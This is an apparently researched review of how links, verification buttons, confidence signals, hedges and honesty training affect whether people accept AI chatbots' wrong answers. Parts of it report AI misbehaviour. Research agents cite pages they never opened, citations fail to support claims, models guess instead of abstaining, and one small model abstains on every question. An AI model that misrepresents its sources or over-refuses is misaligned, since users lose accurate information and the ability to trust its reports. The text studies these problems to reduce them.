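Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The rise for right answers was not significant by itself, but links had significantly different effects on right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), as one would expect if some people used the links to check. When links came with an explanation, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as they did with neither.

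Links alone look best in this table partly because Theta was wrong half the time. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would answer 69% of questions correctly with links alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Links alone do better than the combination only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. People might well behave differently with a more accurate AI, but the calculation gives a company with a good model a reason to keep the explanations, even though they lead people to accept more of its errors.

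Although the links reduced acceptance of wrong answers in this experiment, they also made those answers look better. When Theta gave no explanation, people rated its justification for wrong answers 2.8 out of 7 without links and 3.9 with them. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 47%.

### Who opened the links, and what it gained them

People opened at least one link in 25.8% of the cases where Theta provided them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time Theta provided them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links.

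When Theta was wrong and people opened a link, they still gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. These people may not have found the right passage, or may have read it and still believed Theta.

Opening links also doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit. Links raised accuracy on Theta's wrong answers by about 8 points. People opened them in only a quarter of those cases, and those who did were 13 points more accurate than those who ignored them, which accounts for about 3 of the 8 points. The rest is hard to explain. People who ignored the links still accepted fewer wrong answers than people who had no links, although they should have accepted more if links only made answers look credible. Some may have become more careful when they saw that they could check, but the experiment did not test this.

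Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave users a different kind of clue. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. However, these arose by chance in only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference. The contradictions were also easy to spot in a single short paragraph.

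### Linking each claim to its evidence

An ordinary citation sends the user to a whole document, where finding the relevant sentence can take minutes. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a chatbot's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims and matches them. Users can see which claims in the answer the papers support, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out.

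Researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and, for another, a simpler interface that showed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence in the chatbot's answer. In each task, participants had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI-written draft about four papers on Mars exploration, and they could ask the chatbot about the papers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues analysed data from 26 participants after excluding 12 others, including some who had rushed or typed gibberish and some who had found the system too slow to use properly.

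Trust in the language model was significantly lower with PaperTrail, averaging 3.68 out of 7, than with the simpler interface, where it averaged 4.22. Reliance hardly differed, averaging 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without (p = 0.31). The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people left unchanged, with 1 meaning no edits.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations. Learning a complicated interface may have taken attention away from editing, and participants did rate PaperTrail as less usable. Because PaperTrail showed its evidence, people may have seen the whole system as reliable even as they came to doubt the model. Seeing the evidence may also have reassured some users and alarmed others, so that the effects cancelled out. Over half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one wrote that it made them depend on the AI more. New questions took about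 90 seconds to answer, which probably added to the pressure.

The PaperTrail result also calls for caution because the tool checked the chatbot's answers, while the experiment measured reliance by how much participants edited an existing draft. Participants who distrusted an answer might have left it out of the draft, and their fewer edits would then have counted as more reliance. The measure also did not distinguish correcting a false claim from rephrasing a true one. In the experiment, lower trust did not lead to more rewriting, but participants may still have caught more errors. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

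### Buttons that check the answer

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a simpler tool with 477 people, who each asked one question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw an icon warning that it might be wrong. A third group could press a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to press it before continuing.

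The conversational style made people trust the false information more. According to Liao and Sundar, it weakened the common assumption that machines are mechanical and lack judgment. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a university news article about the experiment, reports that one of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The warning icon did not offset misplaced trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it.

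That is a much higher rate than for opening links, probably because pressing a button takes less effort than reading a web page. The participants also had only one answer to consider and knew they were testing a product. Those who chose to press the button may have been suspicious already. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but people might learn to press it without paying attention, as with other cognitive forcing functions.

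Yazan (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they could check its answers through web search or another chatbot. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer. An optional checking tool may therefore miss the people who overrely most, just as ChatGPT's Study Mode may. People who consulted other AI sources tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not.

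### How often people open sources in everyday use

People open sources less often in everyday use than in most experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. This counts only the first three sources, the ones Google displayed on a computer without a further click. People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one), so they did not appear to be checking the summary that way.

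In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches, and 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never made such a visit. Many sessions involved no web search and so may have had no links to open. The rate was higher when people were also browsing sites for software developers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%), but some of those visits were probably to use a tool or read further rather than to check an answer.

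People asked to judge an answer's accuracy don't necessarily open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%. They were still satisfied with most of the systems, including some with less accurate references.

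| Research | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answers with links where the person opened at least one | 25.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicks on references, for the system with the most | about 12% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations that the person checked with the mouse | 9.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions that led to an outside website | 5.4% |
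| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to pages with an AI Overview that led to a cited source | about 1% |

These rates have different denominators, so their exact order means little. The comparison in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that opening a link makes a person at most 13 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong answer. With an effect that large, links would prevent about 34 errors per 1,000 wrong answers if people opened them for 26% of those answers, but only about one if they opened them for 1%. The real benefit could be larger if people open links mainly when an answer surprises them or when a mistake would be serious.

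### When the cited page doesn't support the answer

Links could help in Kim and colleagues' experiment because the linked pages were more accurate than the answers. The researchers had asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, to justify each wrong answer, and it still returned real, relevant pages where a reader could find the correct fact. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources would probably not help and might do harm by making the answer look more trustworthy.

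A link might not have helped the man who replaced salt with sodium bromide. Suppose ChatGPT had linked its sentence about bromide to a page on diet that never mentioned bromide. He would have discovered that the page didn't support the claim if he had opened it, but otherwise the link would only have reassured him. A link to a chemistry page might even have seemed to confirm the advice.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots told to cite their sources did so in 85% to 98% of their answers about the news. The same paper cites growing evidence that citations "routinely fail to support the claims they accompany". Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support.

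A model can also cite a page that it never opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured this for AI systems that search the web and write reports. Depending on the set of questions, OpenAI's Sol opened 16% to 30% of the pages it cited and Luna opened 9% to 19%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened less than 4%. A model may have seen enough of a page in the search results to cite it correctly, so these figures are not error rates. But a reader can't tell from a link whether the model read the whole page, an extract or only the title.

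Even accurate citations can give a one-sided picture. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that ChatGPT cited about 13% of the pages its searches returned. Most of the rest may have been irrelevant or repetitive, but if some conflicted with the answer, a user could open every cited page and find only support for it.

Making links more prominent won't solve these problems, because a misleading citation would then reassure more of the people who don't open it. The developer can train the model to cite only pages that support its claims, or the deployer can check citations automatically and remove those that fail. Automatic checks also make mistakes. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the part of PaperTrail that identifies claims, it found 88% of the claims people had marked in one set of scientific texts and 62% in another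 set, which a language model had produced. A claim the software misses goes unchecked, and users may assume it passed.

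## Do confidence indicators and admissions of doubt change what users accept?

A signal of doubt takes less effort to use than a source because it comes with the answer, while checking a source means leaving the answer to read something else. The product can show a percentage such as "85% confident", or put a label or colour on all or part of the answer. The wording of the answer can also express doubt. A general hedge ("It's not clear, but it seems like...") presents the matter as uncertain, while a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but I'd guess...") presents the model as uncertain. Experiments on users' reactions apply whether the signal comes from the model's training or from the product.

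### When a signal of doubt helps

Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers, 160 right and 40 wrong, and users accept 90% of them. The chatbot then labels 50 of the answers "low confidence", and users accept only 40% of those. How much this reduces overreliance depends on how many of the labeled answers are wrong.

| | Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | Right answers accepted, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 36 | 144 |
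| 30 labels on wrong answers, 20 on right ones | 21 | 134 |
| Labels placed at random (10 on wrong answers, 40 on right ones) | 31 | 124 |
| 30 labels on wrong answers, 20 on right ones, but users ignore them | 36 | 144 |

With well-placed labels, users accept 15 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones. With random labels, they accept only 5 fewer wrong answers and 20 fewer right ones. So the signal has to show lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones, and users have to act on the difference. Calibration alone doesn't achieve this. If the product showed "80% confident" next to all 200 answers, 160 of which are right, the figure would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the 40 errors.

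A badly placed signal can still help if it makes people look up the answer, because they may then find the correct one.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles this example. In one version, the researchers hedged only the conversation turns where the AI was wrong. People accepted 34% of these turns, compared with 59% without the hedges, and accepted correct turns about as often as before. In another version, the hedges appeared where the AI was uncertain, and 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the hedged correct turns fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. None of the differences in this second version was statistically significant. Only perfect placement brought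 a clear benefit, and no product can achieve that because it would have to know which answers are wrong.

### First-person and general hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in an early large experiment with 404 American crowd workers. Three of the researchers later ran the experiment on links with the fictional AI Theta. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group and impersonal for the other. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue whether the answer was right.

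People gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time without hedges, 77.6% with general hedges and 74.8% with first-person hedges. Their accuracy was 63.9%, 67.9% and 72.8%, respectively. Only the first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the evidence that first-person wording works better is weaker than these averages suggest.

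Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong AI answers separately. They had not planned this analysis, and it uses several statistical models, so comparisons between the groups are rough. The table restates their accuracy figures as acceptance rates. For the group without AI, it shows how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

| Group and type of answer | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right |
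|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35.3% | 77.9% |
| AI without hedges | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| General hedges: answers without a hedge | 67.2% | 94.8% |
| General hedges: answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 83.1% |
| First-person hedges: answers without a hedge | 56.4% | 92.2% |
| First-person hedges: answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 89.2% |

General hedges seem to have affected only the answers they were attached to. People who saw them accepted unhedged errors as often as people who never saw a hedge. People who saw first-person hedges accepted fewer errors even in unhedged answers, as if they had become warier of the whole system. This could explain why first-person hedges had a larger effect overall, even though adding one to an answer made less difference than adding a general hedge.

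Random hedges could improve accuracy here because people were able to look for better information. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Caution was also unusually useful because the AI's accuracy was low. A first-person hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.0. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, random first-person hedges would raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 26% of the time. For general hedges, the threshold would be about 43%. To benefit from hedging, a product with a more accurate model would have to hedge wrong answers more often than right ones.

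Even with first-person hedges, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. The group without any AI was the most accurate, at 74.2%.

### Percentages, labels and highlighted words

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most people also saw a signal of high or low confidence: a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or worded confidence with icons for sources.

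People rated the accuracy of answers 3.77 out of 5 when they came with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 when they came with a low-confidence signal. The form of the signal made no significant difference to these ratings, but people trusted the chatbot slightly less when it showed a percentage than when it showed a label (d = 0.13).

Participants also had trouble judging the content itself. They rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, though one wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day and another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. The experiment measured opinions about a single screenshot, and nobody had to act on the answer, so it can't show whether a low confidence percentage would stop someone from taking the wrong dose. But it gives little reason to expect a large effect.

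Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that they interpreted confidence percentages differently, which may keep the percentages from working as intended. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. A user who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" has less reason to check the answer than one who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

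Another option is to show which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 graduates, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now dated. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw red highlights on words the model had given a low probability. A control group saw no signal. As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, half of the AI's answers were wrong, and people could open links or search the web.

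None of the signals significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. The highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% without a signal), and this increase did not depend detectably on whether the AI was right. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, by contrast, highlighted words made people follow bad advice less often on reasoning questions. Agreement may have increased because people took unhighlighted words as verified. But a word's probability reflects how predictable the wording was, so a model can state a false claim in highly probable words.

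The diagram of scores had a different side effect, which was that people checked sources less. Those who saw it opened links for about 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed to let people judge the answer without outside sources. The paper's text and tables give somewhat different figures for some measures, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size. People who rely on the model's own assessment instead of a source will miss the errors the model is confident about.

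The model's confidence scores were often high even when its answers were wrong, which may be why the single score didn't help. The experiment therefore tested unreliable scores as well as a way of displaying them. It does not show that first-person wording works better than a number, because no group saw a first-person hedge.

### What models know and what people think they know

A model often has better information about its errors than its answers convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured this difference with 301 participants, who read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The study took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. GPT-3.5 and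 PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

The calibration gap is the difference between how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely people's estimates of that accuracy do. The gap was large for all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people expected the models to be right more often than they were.

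The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' confidence and people's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, most of which people did not get from the explanations.

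In a second experiment, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's answers came with a long explanation (typically 115 words), a short one (34 words) or only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The other models' answers varied in a similar way. People scored 0.54 for telling right from wrong with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no real difference. A product that adds a hedge but also makes the answer longer could therefore cancel out part of the hedge's effect.

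The second experiment also varied the wording between "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", and people's confidence rose at each step. To simulate a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the two happened to agree, such as those where "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. Both gaps were smaller in these cases than with ordinary explanations.

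But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. As in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, doubting the AI did little to help people who didn't know a better answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could search for one. Putting a source or a way to contact an expert next to a product's doubtful answers might help users more than making the doubt more visible.

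### Politeness, earlier answers and language

People's reactions to a hedge also depend on its context. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *REL-A.I.*, using nine experiments with 450 people. Participants played a trivia game in which an AI gave only the beginning of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the AI, winning a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look up the answer later for no points. This design isolates the effect of the wording, but it removes the content that people would normally use to judge an answer.

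In the 2024 preprint *Rel-A.I.*, polite greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised users' ratings of the AI's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. According to the published summary, these greetings made people see the AI as more competent and rely on it 30% more. The 30% was the difference in reliance between groups of users whose impressions of the AI's competence had changed by different amounts. Those users may have differed in other ways, so the figure does not measure the effect of adding a greeting. Even a small effect matters to developers, though, because a greeting contains no information about whether the answer is right.

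People also relied on the AI about 10% more for questions that involved calculation, even when it expressed the same degree of confidence.

Hedges can also affect users differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual people play the same kind of trivia game in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair of languages. People relied on strongly confident phrases 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on phrases that expressed doubt more in Japanese than in English. Polite Japanese often uses such phrases, so speakers may hear them as good manners rather than as a warning.

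The same study measured how often GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B were wrong when they used strongly confident phrases. For GPT-4o, the rate was 11.3% in English and 14.9% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by how often people relied on such phrases and got an overreliance risk of 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. The calculation combines the models' error rates on exam questions with people's reliance rates on geography questions. It also covers only strongly confident answers, which were less common in Japanese, where 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed doubt. The comparison between languages is therefore weak evidence of how many errors speakers accept in total. The models are from 2024, so the error rates may be out of date, but people probably still interpret their own languages the same way.

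People relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." even more than on strongly confident ones. The models seldom expressed any degree of confidence unless the researchers prompted them to. An answer with no confidence signal may therefore be riskier than one worded with too much certainty.

### When hesitation makes an AI more credible

Some people take an admission of doubt as a reason to trust the system. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed saw a low-confidence signal as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI expressed uncertainty, most of those who had seen hedges (102 of 186) thought it had been unable to answer the question properly, which is the interpretation that should make people careful. A few thought it wanted to seem thoughtful, protect its credibility or avoid liability. Participants who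 had seen hedges still rated the AI's trustworthiness about as highly as those who hadn't.

Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, in which people played a word game with advice from GPT, as evidence that expressing a medium level of uncertainty can increase trust. However, *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that people were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that included added doubt or certainty. Higher trust might be appropriate if the AI expresses doubt in the right places, but it could increase overreliance if people extend that trust to answers the AI doesn't hedge.

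Nguyen and Do tested hesitant wording and cognitive forcing with Vietnamese university students in 2026 and found that neither reduced overreliance. They concluded that students took hesitation as intellectual humility and felt more comfortable deferring to the AI. But the experiment was small, and students who saw hesitant wording showed some resistance to changing their answers, though not a significant amount. This is too little evidence to conclude that hesitation has no effect, and it doesn't support the idea that hesitation increases overreliance. It is a reason to repeat the larger American experiments in other countries.

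Other users may simply not notice the doubt, as Denecke and Gabarron's test of medical advice suggested.

### When most answers carry a hedge

There is little direct evidence on constant hedging, but it might make people less willing to use an AI. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where half of the answers carried a hedge, first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but general hedges did not reduce it. One participant called the AI "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust. Customers might switch to a chatbot that sounds more confident but is no more accurate.

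People who keep using a model may adjust to how confident it usually sounds. In one experiment in the *Rel-A.I.* preprint, people saw moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's..." from two AIs, one otherwise very confident and the other otherwise unsure. They relied on the same phrases significantly more when they came from the unsure AI. If a model hedges nearly everything, users may come to read "I believe it's" as a strong endorsement.

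Companies nevertheless have a reason to make their AI hedge often. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was right, people who had seen a high-confidence signal lost an average of 0.57 points of trust out of 5, compared with 0.41 for people who had seen a low-confidence one, partly because their trust had started higher. The researchers suggest that cautious signals may be preferable, since people mind a confident error more than an unnecessary warning.

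Hedging too often makes hedges less informative, though. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that it hedges 90% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. Of the 810 answers it hedges, 11% are wrong, barely more than the 10% among all its answers. If it instead hedges 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, it hedges 105 answers, and 57% of those are wrong. This leaves 40 wrong answers unhedged instead of 10, but it gives users a much better reason to check the hedged ones.

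The same policy becomes less useful as the model improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, a chatbot that hedges 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones will hedge 61 answers, of which 12 are wrong. A user who looks up every hedged answer will find that about four out of five were right.

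## How does honesty training change the answers that users receive?

Developers can train a model to signal doubt where it is likely to be wrong by rewarding it for declining to answer when it doesn't know, for stating a confidence that matches its accuracy, or for reporting its own mistakes. Declining to answer protects even users who never check anything, because it withholds an answer they might have accepted. When the model states its confidence or reports its mistakes, users still get the answer and may ignore the confidence level or report.

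### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

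Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. One answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and the other always guesses. The guessing model scores higher, so a developer who chooses models by their test results will choose it. Of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer containing made-up facts.

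The errors begin earlier, when the model learns from large amounts of text. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so the model must have learned it from the text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual scoring discourages that. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing useful.

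This argument explains why guessing would persist, but it doesn't measure how much of it comes from the tests. Other evidence suggests that models could abstain better using information they already have. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten small models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and measured how strongly each model leaned towards answering before it wrote its first word. This leaning separated the two kinds of question fairly well (0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small program that read the relevant parts of the models' internal activity made better decisions about when to answer, by 12.2 percentage points. An unanswerable question is not quite the same as one whose answer the model doesn't know, but the result suggests that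 training could teach models to make better use of this information.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

Suppose the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score for answering is

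*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score for answering, *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model therefore gets its best expected score by answering only when its chance of being right, *p*, is above the threshold, *t*.

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which by its own formula corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty rises to 9, and the model that is 80% likely to be right should abstain too.

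The right threshold depends on the use. A penalty of 3 makes sense if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be too lenient for drug doses and too strict for film trivia. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harms, since these vary with the problem and the user. They would instead state the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that a single model can adapt to any threshold. They also want to add the rule to established tests, because a developer can easily neglect a separate test for made-up facts if guessing still raises scores on all the others.

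### Rewarding "I don't know"

The same logic can apply during training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and highly rewarded answers become more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and tried several rewards for "I don't know".

If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct and the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *a*, or *p* > (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows this threshold alongside the results for Qwen-3-4B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

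| Training of Qwen-3-4B | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no option to abstain | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| None, with the option | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstaining earns −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

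With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model never abstained, which fits the calculation because even a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time. With a reward of 0.3, wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. When the model answered, it was right 82% of the time.

It is fairer to compare the trained model with the untrained model that had the option to abstain. The trained model gave 17.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers, but also 17.4 points fewer right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, training gained nothing over adding "I don't know" to the list of options. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, training raised the score from −16.5 to 17.1 points per 100 questions. Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points in the table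 may be due to chance.

The same reward can also make a model useless. Granite-3.3-2B, a smaller model that got 46.8% of these questions right before training, output "I don't know" for every question when abstaining earned 0.3. One would expect this from a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because its average chance of success is below the 65% at which answering earns as much as abstaining.

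On mathematics problems without answer options, the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, the model answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Its accuracy did improve, from 46% to 66%, and its wrong answers fell to 34%.

Jha and colleagues first trained Granite to abstain, using examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Compared with the untrained model, it gave half as many wrong answers and lost about 10 points of accuracy, which is how they present the result. Compared with the model that had only reinforcement learning, its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower, but its share of right answers was 31 points lower. It was also right less often when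 it did answer (57% against 66%). This is probably because random examples teach a model to say "I don't know" without teaching it when to.

Replacing only the answers that the untrained model had got wrong gave worse results, although it should have worked better. The model trained this way abstained on 44% of the problems and was right on 39% of those it answered. Jha and colleagues suspect that it had seen too many examples of "I don't know", about 60% of the total, and that reinforcement learning could not undo the effect.

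### Training stated confidence to match accuracy

A model trained with one abstention reward has one level of caution, though a medical product and a quiz need different levels. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a version of Qwen-3-4B that adjusts to any confidence threshold *t*. They stated a random threshold with each training question and penalized wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*). This rule is sound for grading tests, but it worked poorly for training in this experiment. The model abstained about as often at every threshold, and it abstained too much even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

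They got better results by having the model state its confidence as a number with every answer. Software can then hide any answer whose confidence falls below the deployer's chosen threshold, with no need to retrain the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models this way. Both groups used the same reward, which gives 1 point for a right answer and then subtracts the squared distance between the stated confidence and the result, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0:

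| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.27. The first term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the model also has no reason to choose a bad answer just so that it can correctly predict the answer is wrong.

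Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. With ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. The new reward reduced that gap to 3 points. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with ordinary training.

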